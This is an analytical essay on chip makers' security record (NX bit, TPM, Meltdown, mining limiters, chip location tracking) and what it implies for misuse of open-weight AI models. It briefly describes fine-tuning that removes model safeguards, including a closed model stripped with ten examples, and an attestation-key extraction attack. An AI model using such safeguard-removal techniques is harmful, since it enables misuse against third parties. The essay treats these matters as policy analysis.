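| Source | What it asks for | Who has to act | Main kind of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Shared tools, with no stated duties | Members who choose to contribute | Deployer security, some file integrity |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA paper | A signature check before testing | Companies that run models | File integrity |
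| Microsoft and NVIDIA paper | An assessment of risks and extra controls | Companies that run models | Deployer security |
| Model Risk Bench | Testing, further training and retesting | Companies that adapt or run models | Deployer security, some misuse prevention |
| Open Agent Safety Platform | Containment and outside monitoring | Companies that run agents | Deployer security, plus protection of others from accidents |
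| NVIDIA's risk assessment | A risk level and the matching approval | NVIDIA's own staff | Potentially all three |

Only two of the six rows include misuse prevention. Model Risk Bench addresses misuse by a company's own users, who usually can't modify the model. NVIDIA's assessment could in principle prevent the release of a dangerous model, but it relies on internal judgement and on a formula that leaves out the number of victims.

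Of these measures, only NVIDIA's assessment could easily stop the company that wrote it from releasing a model. But the head of a business unit has the final say on a level 4 model, and that person will often want to ship it. The ethics committee that reviews level 5 models has less of a stake in any one product, though it is still part of NVIDIA. The other measures mostly mean more work for customers, and some of that work may involve buying more from NVIDIA or its partners. For example, companies can deploy models trained with the help of Model Risk Bench through NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models.

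All the measures are voluntary for developers outside the Alliance, but customers could push them to adopt some. If banks and governments refused unsigned models, a Chinese developer that wanted their business would have to sign its files even if it hadn't joined. The same pressure could lead developers to run some of the tests in Model Risk Bench. It would do little to spread safeguards against criminals, because customers have much less reason to demand them.

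Outsiders can verify some of these measures well. Anyone with the right public key can check a signature, and anyone with enough computing power can download Nemotron and test it. The decisions behind a release are much harder to examine. NVIDIA says it puts the relevant results of its risk evaluations in its model cards, the documents that accompany its models, but it did not state in its Nemotron-Nano documentation whether it had tested the model for tampering. The company's voluntary commitments to the White House may change how much of this information outsiders see.

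The prediction that suppliers would neglect misuse prevention is therefore fairly well supported. None of the four initiatives from 2026 is meant to govern when a developer should publish weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA recognise that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, and respond by advising companies that receive a model of uncertain origin. Technical difficulty only partly explains the neglect, since measures such as staged release are already possible.

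NVIDIA and Microsoft both publish models and chose which documents to write, so they could have added a short code for their own releases. A supplier could fairly object that rules about releases don't belong in guidance for companies that run models, but that doesn't explain the lack of a separate code. Writing one would have taken little effort, though following it might have meant not releasing some models.

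Scale's work on dangerous prompts is a partial exception. Scale tried to make an NVIDIA model refuse to help with weapons and attacks, and accepted that this would cause legitimate users some annoyance. If a supplier delayed or withheld a release for safety reasons, that would be stronger evidence against the prediction. NVIDIA might not announce such a decision, so a lack of public examples wouldn't prove that it had never made one.

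In September 2025, Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, an open model that generates speech, after finding that people had used it in ways Microsoft had not intended. Copies were already circulating and stayed available. Microsoft deserves some credit for acting, but it did so too late to take the model back, and VibeVoice was a research project with little revenue at stake.

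## How chip makers led earlier security standards

Most of NVIDIA's security guidance for open-weight models dates from 2026, which is too recent to show how the company will behave when security becomes expensive. AMD and Intel have a longer record. Since the late 1990s they have built a defence against viruses into their processors, helped create a security chip that Windows 11 now requires, and dealt with two serious processor flaws.

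### The no-execute bit

In the early 2000s, many attacks on PCs relied on buffer overflows. A buffer is a fixed space that a program sets aside in memory for input such as a name or a web address. If the program doesn't check the input's length, an attacker can send more than fits, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker hides instructions in the input and overwrites the part of memory that determines where the processor goes next, so that the processor runs those instructions.

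This works only if the processor will run instructions from an area meant for data. Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) explains that Windows PCs allowed this before 2004, even when a program had requested the memory only for reading and writing.

The no-execute bit closes this gap. A computer keeps a table of the pages, or blocks of memory, that each program uses. The new bit in a page's entry records whether the page may contain instructions. If a program tries to run something from a page marked as data, the processor blocks it and alerts Windows, which usually shuts the program down. In *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to Windows XP Service Pack 2, Andersen and Abella (2004) admitted that a crash was not ideal for the user, but argued that malicious code could easily do more damage if it ran and spread.

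AMD put the circuitry into its Athlon 64 chips before Windows could use it. Virus Bulletin's *Security-conscious processors* (2004) reported in January that the feature would stay inactive until Microsoft released Service Pack 2, and that AMD's marketing director expected to find a catchy name in the meantime. On 9 August, AMD (2004) announced "Enhanced Virus Protection" and told customers they could feel more secure when emailing, sharing music files and downloading photos.

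The feature's name overstated the protection it gave. Kubicki (2004) pointed out in *A bit about the NX bit; Virus Protection Woes* that the feature stopped only some buffer overflows, and compared it to an emergency patch for a design that was easy to exploit. An attacker who can't add new instructions can sometimes string together instructions already in the program. The feature also does little to stop a virus that a user installs by mistake. The Register (2004) reported in December that the Dutch advertising board had found AMD's adverts misleading because the protection worked only with Service Pack 2.

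The feature probably cost the chip makers little, though the exact amount is unclear. AMD shipped it months before customers could benefit from it, and Intel planned to include it even in its budget Celeron D chips, according to TechSpot's *Intel to incorporate Execute Disable Bit technology into new processors*.

Software developers had more to do, because some legitimate programs generate instructions while they run and could crash until their developers marked the right pages as executable. In Microsoft's tests, some PCs became unstable or failed to start in the processor mode that the feature needed. To limit the disruption, Microsoft set the protection to cover only Windows' own system programs and any others that opted in. Many everyday programs therefore had no hardware protection unless somebody changed the default settings. This fits Anderson's view that the seller of a platform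 avoids making work for developers.

Intel followed AMD within about a year, and no government had ordered either company to act. The blog OS/2 Museum explains that Intel needed the feature in any processor compatible with AMD's 64-bit design, but also added it to some of its 32-bit chips, presumably because Microsoft had asked for it. Andersen and Abella's guide makes that more likely, since it describes Microsoft working with processor companies to encourage adoption.

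So the market produced a useful defence fairly quickly. It also protected people who hadn't paid for it, because a worm that fails to take over one PC can't use that PC to attack others. Varian had pointed out that few people would pay just to protect others, but this defence protected the buyer's own computer too.

### The Trusted Platform Module

Chip makers took much longer to get people to use their next security product. In January 1999 Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, according to FIDIS, a European research network. The alliance published its first full specification in February 2001. Two years later Intel, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and HP founded the Trusted Computing Group to take over the work, Tech Monitor reported. At that point only IBM had brought products to market. The group's chair, Jim Ward of IBM, told Tech Monitor that it was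 "a big ball that's going to take a while to get rolling".

The group's main product was the design for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that keeps cryptographic keys out of reach of ordinary software. As a PC starts up, the TPM also stores hashes of the software that loads. If the hashes show that an intruder has changed that software, the TPM can withhold the key that unlocks the PC's encrypted disk. It can also prove to a remote computer what software the PC is running, which is an early form of attestation.

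A company can use this kind of proof to check whether its employees' laptops are safe, but it is just as useful to a film studio that wants to stop customers from copying films. Anderson (2003), in *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, described how Disney could refuse to send a film to any PC that wasn't running an approved player. He answered "security for whom?" when people told him that PC security was surely a good thing.

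Anderson thought both Intel and Microsoft had commercial reasons to serve the studios. Intel already had most of the market for PC processors, so it could grow only if the market did. It wanted the PC to become the centre of home entertainment, and feared that other devices would take that role if PCs couldn't protect films and music. Microsoft could use the technology to fight piracy and, more importantly, to make it harder for customers to leave. In Anderson's example, a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients might need permission from each of them before it could switch to a rival's word processor.

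In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called the scheme "treacherous computing" because it would make computers obey large companies instead of their owners. He accepted that its supporters were often right about its benefits but thought these were minor compared with the loss of freedom.

Both men overestimated how quickly this would happen. Anderson warned that by 2008 the consequences of turning the technology off might be intolerable, but hardly anybody had turned it on. Wilson (2011), in *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*, described a conference of TPM enthusiasts at which a speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did. Nobody had a way to count how many of the chips were in use, but Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology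 pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'* reports an estimate of only 1 to 2% from Stephen Sprague. His company sold TPM services, so he had a reason to emphasise the untapped potential.

Sprague blamed ignorance, saying most of the managers he visited didn't know their PCs had the chip. Some analysts thought companies had cheaper and more flexible ways to protect themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) blamed the default setting. According to a summary of its white paper published by the Trusted Computing Group, the group had advised manufacturers in 2005 to let users choose whether to turn the chip on, to protect privacy and users' control of their machines. Several large manufacturers shipped PCs with the chip off and others handled it differently, so software developers had little reason to rely on a chip that might not be available. The NSA concluded that the policy had held back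 the use of more than 400 million TPMs.

The chip makers and their partners had therefore met part of Anderson's objection, but this made the product less useful, because a security feature that requires a decision from every user will reach few of them, however cheap it is.

### Who made people use it

The American military was an early and very large customer for TPMs. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the US Army was about to require a TPM in all new computers. A year later, the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the requirement to every new server, desktop, laptop and handheld computer for which a TPM was available. Anyone who bought a machine without one had to justify it in writing.

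The Department of Defense's rule requiring TPMs probably did less for adoption than it seems. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains that TPMs were already standard on most new equipment and that the department wanted them for software it expected to use later. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption program, could use the chip, but it hadn't passed the required federal tests, so the department's staff weren't yet allowed to rely on it. The rule therefore ensured that the department had the chips, but not that anyone used them. It may still have reassured PC makers that the chip was worth including. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) cites a current rule that still requires TPMs in many defence devices.

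Microsoft had more influence on ordinary PCs. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* state that since 28 July 2016, manufacturers of new models for desktop Windows have had to include version 2.0 of the chip and turn it on by default. Windows sets the chip up automatically, so users no longer have to know it exists, and uses it to protect things like sign-in PINs.

In June 2021 Microsoft went further and required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11. Its announcement, *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* (2021), cited growing attacks on firmware, the basic software that starts a computer. Microsoft also said its "secured-core" PCs were twice as resistant to malware as others. Those PCs have several protections besides the TPM, so the figure doesn't show how much the TPM contributes.

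Microsoft could insist on this because PC makers can't easily sell PCs without Windows. It also had little to lose, because the cost fell mainly on people whose computers still worked but didn't meet the new requirements, which included a fairly modern processor as well as the TPM. In December 2024, as the end of support for Windows 10 approached, Hosking (2024) reminded readers on Microsoft's community site that the TPM was still a key minimum requirement. Some of those readers would have had to buy a new PC, which would have benefited chip makers and Microsoft, whose software comes with most PCs. The requirement may well have been justified on security grounds, but it wasn't a sacrifice for the companies involved.

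The fears of 2002 also look more reasonable now than they did in 2011. In a 2015 note, Stallman called the TPM a "total failure" as a tool for controlling copying, and concluded that the chips then available weren't dangerous. By 2022 he had changed his mind, because TPM 2.0 supports the kind of remote attestation he had warned about. In his best example, Google offers a service that checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, and some banking apps refuse to work on a modified version called GrapheneOS, even though the phone's owner chose to install it.

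### Meltdown and Spectre

The first two cases concern security features that chip makers could advertise. The third instead concerns a security flaw that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, reported to Intel in June 2017.

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and doing the work in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. A malicious program can infer what the processor was handling from differences in how quickly it can read memory. The Meltdown attack used these traces to read the operating system's protected memory, while Spectre made other programs leak their own secrets. On a shared cloud server, such attacks could expose another customer's data.

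Google's Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Intel (2018) wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Google extended this deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on the fixes. A core group developed the fixes, and Intel then briefed selected computer makers and cloud companies, which had to keep the information secret. The news leaked before then, and Google published its findings on 3 January.

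US-CERT, the US government's main cybersecurity response team, learned of the flaws that day from the public announcement. So did CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate their responses to such flaws. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January.

AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also answered the committee's questions, and SecurityWeek reported that neither they nor Intel had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before the disclosure. The Senate Commerce Committee wrote to 12 companies. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* reports that the committee's chairman, John Thune, said only IBM reported contacting the US government before the disclosure.

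Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reports that Intel told customers including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo about the flaw before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of it from news reports, and one of its officials said it "certainly would have liked to have been notified". The White House's top cybersecurity official said that the NSA hadn't known either. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process* reports that senators heard at a July 2018 hearing that Huawei had also been told in advance.

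Intel had a reasonable argument for telling so few people. It sells components, so it needs computer makers, cloud companies and software developers to deliver its fixes. Each extra person who knew about the flaws made a leak more likely, and a leak before the fixes were ready would have helped attackers. Intel knew of no attacks that had used the flaws, and many fixes were in place when the news came out.

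Intel's argument is weaker when applied to the people who had to install those fixes. The House committee had asked whether Intel had analysed how the secrecy might affect critical services such as healthcare and energy. Intel replied that the industrial control systems behind much of the country's infrastructure were probably at low risk, because they rarely run unfamiliar software. It also argued that warning the operators of such systems would not have produced fixes any sooner. Intel did not discuss hospitals, which could have used a warning to plan tests and decide which machines to update first, even if the fixes had come no sooner.

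The risk of a leak also doesn't explain very well why the companies left out CERT/CC, whose job includes keeping such secrets while companies prepare fixes. They told those who could help repair their products, mostly customers and business partners, and apparently thought much less about everyone else. This is easier to explain by commercial habit than by bad faith.

Intel wrote that the response had taken thousands of hours of work across several companies. Owners of affected machines also lost some speed. The main fix for Meltdown hides the operating system's memory while ordinary programs run, which gives the processor extra work each time a program asks the operating system for help. Tasks that do this constantly, such as reading and writing large numbers of files, slow down most. The slowdown came after owners had bought their machines and Intel had been paid for the processors. Intel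 promised processors with changes to address such flaws later in 2018, so it also stood to sell some of those owners a replacement.

Congress asked questions but did not impose a rule. Arm sent its chief marketing officer to the Senate Commerce Committee's July hearing, according to the witness list for *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018), but Intel declined to testify, CyberScoop reported. Senator Thune wanted the industry to improve its practice without a mandate from Congress, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Six months before the hearing, Intel had made a public "Security First Pledge", saying it hoped to lead the industry in transparency, so its refusal to testify was not a strong start.

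### Who set the pace

| Case | Who paid | Who gained | What drove adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-execute bit | Chip makers (a little) and developers of incompatible software | PC owners, other people exposed to worms, and chip makers with a feature to advertise | Competition between AMD and Intel, and support in Windows |
| TPM | PC buyers, including people who had to replace older machines | PC owners, employers, Microsoft and sellers of new PCs | Military purchasing rules at first, then Microsoft's requirements |
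| Meltdown and Spectre fixes | Chip makers, software companies and owners of slower machines | Owners of affected machines, with earlier warning for selected companies | Google's deadline for publication |

Chip makers led on security when it was cheap and they could sell it. AMD invested in the no-execute bit before any customer could use it, and Intel helped start work on trusted computing years before there was much demand. These protections were better than none, even if the marketing exaggerated them.

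In every case, though, somebody else decided when the protection reached people. The no-execute bit did nothing on most PCs until Microsoft supported it. The TPM went unused in hundreds of millions of machines until Microsoft made manufacturers turn it on. Google's deadline set the date by which processor companies had to have their fixes ready. The protections reached people because a company with power over the chip makers or their customers wanted them to. A government mandate wasn't essential, since the US military's rule mostly required equipment that manufacturers already sold.

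NVIDIA could soon have some of that power. If it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could require a valid signature on every model file there, much as Microsoft required a working TPM. It would also have to decide whom to warn first when somebody discovers a dangerous flaw in a popular model, as Intel did with flaws in its chips. Intel's record suggests that large customers would hear early and public bodies might not.

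Three cases are a small sample, and none of them involves NVIDIA. PCs also had an independent software company, Microsoft, that could push chip makers towards better security. The market for open-weight models has many developers and no equivalent of Windows, so a chip maker would face less of this pressure.

### When the buyer is the threat

A more basic limit of the comparison is that the protections people adopted defend a machine's buyer against somebody else. An administrator can switch off no-execute protection in Windows' settings, but this matters little because few owners want to make their own computers easier to attack. A safeguard against misuse of an open-weight model, however, has to work against the person who controls the machine.

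Copy protection is the closest parallel to this problem. Anderson recounts the view of Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe, that one sometimes wants to constrain a user, for example to stop people from turning back a car's odometer before they sell it. The film studios also wanted to constrain users, and they had money, lawyers and the attention of Congress. Even so, companies ended up using methods other than the TPM for copy protection on PCs, and by 2015 the TPM was used only for purposes its critics didn't mind. The future victims of AI-assisted hacking are much less organised than the studios were, and most of them don't know that they will be victims.

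Banking apps that reject modified phones have been more successful at constraining the phone's owner. They work because the customer wants something that only the bank's computers can provide, so the bank can first require proof that the phone is unmodified. But someone who has already downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer or the chip maker.

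## Limits on the use of chips, and how chip makers met them

A chip could prevent misuse of an open-weight model only by restraining the person who bought or rented it. Chip makers have tried milder versions of this. Intel once sold processors that could identify their owners' computers, and NVIDIA slowed its gaming cards for customers who used them to mine cryptocurrency. NVIDIA is now in a much larger dispute over whether its chips should report their location.

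### Intel's serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that its next PC processor, the Pentium III, would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Banks could use the number to check that a customer was logging in from their usual computer, and companies could use it to keep track of their computers. Intel planned to ship the processors with the feature turned on.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center and another campaign group, Junkbusters, called for a boycott within days, under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". They feared that websites would use the number to combine their records about the same person. Users couldn't delete the number as they could a cookie, because it was built into the processor. Intel quickly agreed to turn the feature off by default and supplied a program for doing so. Programmers then showed that other software could turn it back on without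 the owner's knowledge. In April 2000 Intel confirmed that its next generation of processors would not have the number.

The number would have done little to stop criminals anyway. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out at the time that a website had to rely on software on the customer's own PC to report the number, and a dishonest customer could change that software. The TPM later dealt with this by signing its reports with a key that ordinary software can't read. Intel was probably right to withdraw the feature, since it offered weak security and posed a real risk to privacy.

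But the protest also shows that a chip maker can expect buyers to object if it tries to restrain them for other people's benefit. The protesters were the people Intel hoped would buy its processors, and the company gave up in 15 months.

### NVIDIA's limiter on mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn money by having computers guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, so their income depends on how many guesses the computers make per second. By early 2021, gaming cards were so profitable for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers struggled to buy them. That February, NVIDIA announced that a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at only about half speed.

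NVIDIA said that its driver, the program through which other software uses the card, looked for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm. The company didn't publish them, but the algorithm is fairly distinctive because it repeatedly reads small pieces of a table of several gigabytes in an unpredictable order, which games rarely do. NVIDIA also told reporters that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

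A few weeks later NVIDIA accidentally disabled the limiter on some machines by releasing a test driver with internal code that restored full mining speed. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, much as copies of a model's weights circulate after release.

The limiter suited NVIDIA commercially. It kept gamers loyal, and NVIDIA announced it on the same day as a separate line of cards for miners. Those cards had no display outputs, so miners who quit mining couldn't sell them to gamers. Many miners had sold their used gaming cards after cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, which hurt NVIDIA's sales of new ones. The mining cards brought in $550 million in the financial year to January 2022, about 2% of NVIDIA's revenue.

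Outsiders eventually found ways around the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and users reported that a driver NVIDIA released that October no longer slowed their cards.

A chip maker can restrain its customers without a law requiring it to, if it has a commercial reason. NVIDIA was willing to annoy one group of buyers because it wanted to please another group and could sell the first a different product. A limit on misuse of open-weight models would neither please another group of buyers nor help sell a different product.

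In May 2022 NVIDIA agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that were unrelated to the limiter. The SEC said the company had failed to tell investors that mining was a significant reason for the growth in its gaming sales during two quarters of 2017. NVIDIA neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC, NVIDIA's own sales staff had reported that miners were driving up demand. A chip maker can therefore learn a good deal about what its customers are doing by talking to them.

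### Chips that report their location

Since 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US government to export certain advanced chips to China. Smugglers evade this rule. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and the Justice Department broke it up. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that NVIDIA itself had complied with the controls.

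The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make it easier to find out where exported chips end up. As drafted, it would allow inspections of data centres, statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signals from the chips are the toughest of these options.

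A chip can prove roughly where it is without a satellite receiver. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer. The check relies on the secret key staying in the chip, because otherwise another machine near the server could answer for it. If the network is slow, honest owners may be unable to prove that their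 chips are where they should be.

In NVIDIA's best-known reply to such proposals, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give them hidden access to it. Reber argued that either would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His examples included the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It gave the authorities a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers then found flaws in it.

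This is a good security argument, because NVIDIA's chips run in hospitals, banks and power companies, and anybody who stole the means to turn them off could do enormous damage. The worry also had a basis in fact, as Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wanted chips not to start up if they lacked the right export licence.

Reber's argument also served NVIDIA's business, because foreign customers would be reluctant to depend on a chip that Washington could switch off. Days before he made it, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors. But the argument is much weaker against location checks, which need neither hidden access nor a way to disable the chip. Reber accepted software that customers could choose to install, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

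In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software of this sort, which lets a data centre's owner monitor the health, power use and location of its chips. The industry still opposed compulsory tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says NVIDIA was more confident in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he said NVIDIA had never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's questions. NVIDIA's later actions were largely consistent with his account, which would otherwise be thin evidence.

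On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Huang was due before the Senate committee three days later, and Congress was close to agreeing on a law. NVIDIA had evidently found a form of tracking it considered practical, at least for large customers, though such software may be easier to provide than a mechanism built into the chip.

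Owners install the software themselves and can remove it, but a cloud company that does so may not get next year's chips from NVIDIA. This gives NVIDIA influence over customers who have already paid. Without that influence, relying on owners to install the software would be a serious weakness. NVIDIA has no such influence over a person who runs a downloaded model on a machine they already own.

### Selling to China

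Huang has long argued that restricting chip sales to China harms American security. In his view, Chinese companies that can't buy NVIDIA's chips will buy Huawei's, giving Huawei the money and software developers it needs to compete around the world. Selling them NVIDIA's chips, he argues, keeps them building on American technology. Huang also told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would avoid relying on American chips because the United States could limit access to them at any time.

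Huawei's progress gives Huang's argument some support, and Gomes adds that DeepSeek produced its R1 model under severe export restrictions, so controls alone can't prevent capable models. But Huang focuses on which chips China uses, while supporters of controls, including Anthropic, care more about how much computing power Chinese developers have. Computing power is scarce, and a developer that gets more of it can train stronger models and run more copies of them. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so chip sales to China also affect which models attackers elsewhere can get.

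Huang estimated in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for NVIDIA that year. According to Faisal, NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. That was about 2% of its total revenue. Losing Chinese sales costs NVIDIA little while its chips are in short supply, but would cost it more if demand elsewhere fell.

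US policy on chip exports to China has changed several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) says that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The arrangement did not cover NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. In January 2026, a new rule let officials consider licences for H200s and similar chips case by case. NVIDIA has since stopped selling H200s under those licences, Faisal reports.

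Congress now wants tighter rules. Beijing objected in July 2026 when lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By 4 December, leaders in both houses had agreed to include them, and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had given the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also describes the endorsement as significant. The measures, as Faisal describes them, are:

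- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make it compulsory to track exported AI chips or to monitor inventories of them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

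None of the three measures was law on 4 December. They have a good chance of passing, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But in 2025 NVIDIA, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

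The dispute shows how NVIDIA behaves when a security rule would cost it sales. The company made a sound argument against kill switches, lobbied against restrictions, offered voluntary software, and made that software compulsory for some customers only when legislation was close. Fear of regulation did eventually produce a security measure, as supporters of suppliers would expect, but only after sustained pressure from Congress. The measure helps enforce export rules, but its location checks would not catch a criminal who uses an open-weight model in a country where NVIDIA may sell its chips.

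### The Megaspeed investigation

Huang's brief absence from NVIDIA has a limited connection with exports. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*, he resigned on 12 November 2026 during an investigation into his affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him 11 days later. The woman used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible export violations, as Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

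That criminal investigation concerns Megaspeed. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. As of November, the Justice Department had not concluded whether the woman was a spy. Congress is also investigating the suspected diversion of NVIDIA's chips to China.

NVIDIA's dealings with its customer Megaspeed are more relevant to stewardship. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that officials first noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. NVIDIA can evidently turn away a customer, but here it seems to have done so only after investigators asked questions.

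When NVIDIA reinstated Huang, it announced that its board had set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and that the company was looking for a chief compliance officer. These are sensible changes. The committee's remit clearly covers smuggled servers, but it's less clear whether it covers the release of a model that is good at hacking.

### What a chip can tell about a model

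Preventing misuse of an open-weight model would require a chip to detect what it is running, which is much harder than tracking its location.

Running an AI model on a chip mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and the multiplications look much the same whether the model is translating a recipe or planning a break-in. The chip's driver or firmware could compare a hash of the weights with a list of banned models, but changing a single weight would change the hash. It could also check the size and order of the grids, which might identify the model's family. That wouldn't reveal whether somebody had removed the model's safeguards, because fine-tuning can change the weights without changing the grids' size.

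NVIDIA could limit Ethereum mining more easily than a chip maker could limit the use of an AI model, because every miner had to do exactly the same calculation for the network to accept the answer. The user of an AI model can compress it, merge it with another or split it across several machines, and still get useful results. Even if a chip could identify a model perfectly, it could not detect the user's purpose. Hugging Face's investigators gave GLM-5.2 real attack commands to analyse, and an attacker might give it very similar ones.

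Chips are much better at keeping secrets. NVIDIA has sold AI chips with a feature called confidential computing since its H100, and a developer can use it to run a closed model on somebody else's machine:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and certifies the matching public key.
2. Before the developer sends the weights in usable form, the chip uses its secret key to sign an attestation.
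3. The developer checks the signature and compares the reported firmware and software with the versions it trusts.
4. If everything matches, the developer releases a key that decrypts the weights inside the protected part of the system. The server's owner can use the model without being able to copy it.

This could help with the problem Hugging Face had in July. A hospital could run a powerful model and keep its records on its own premises, without depending on a hosted service, while the developer kept the weights secret. But the protection isn't perfect. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets somebody with physical access to a server extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems using cheap equipment, and that person may be the one the developer doesn't trust.

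The method works because the developer can withhold the decryption key. Once anyone can download the weights, there is no key to withhold, so a chip maker would instead have to make its chips reject every model without an approved signature.

Restricting AI chips to approved models would be roughly like what games console makers already do. They control the hardware, the operating system and the shop, and their consoles run only approved games. But an AI chip is valuable largely because its owner can run anything on it. To block unapproved models, the chip maker would have to control the firmware, the driver and every program that could send the chip arithmetic. Otherwise someone could write a new program that did the same arithmetic. Scientists who write their own software would need permission to use it, and somebody would have to decide which models to approve.

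Rival chip makers would also have to agree. If NVIDIA and AMD locked their chips and Huawei did not, people who wanted to run unapproved models could buy Huawei's. An agreement among competitors about what their customers may run might break competition law. It would not affect chips already in use.

### The case for governing through hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that hardware should still play a large part in governing open weights. Most countries can't train advanced models. Only 30 have public cloud facilities with AI chips, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters. So downloading open weights is one of the few ways poorer countries can build AI systems they control. If rich countries restrict those weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips,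 unsupervised copies and suppliers Western regulators can't reach.

The argument about access is persuasive, but the evidence that restrictions make the world less safe is weaker. The smuggling cases show that people evade controls, but not that the controls increase total risk, because the smugglers might have moved far more chips if the trade had been legal. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used prohibited AI tools. This is evidence about employees ignoring company rules, and it doesn't help much in predicting what would happen if fewer weights were available.

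Gomes also argues that restricting the publication of weights leaves part of the problem unsolved, because closed models can be fine-tuned too. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company that runs such a service can screen the examples and cut off customers, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

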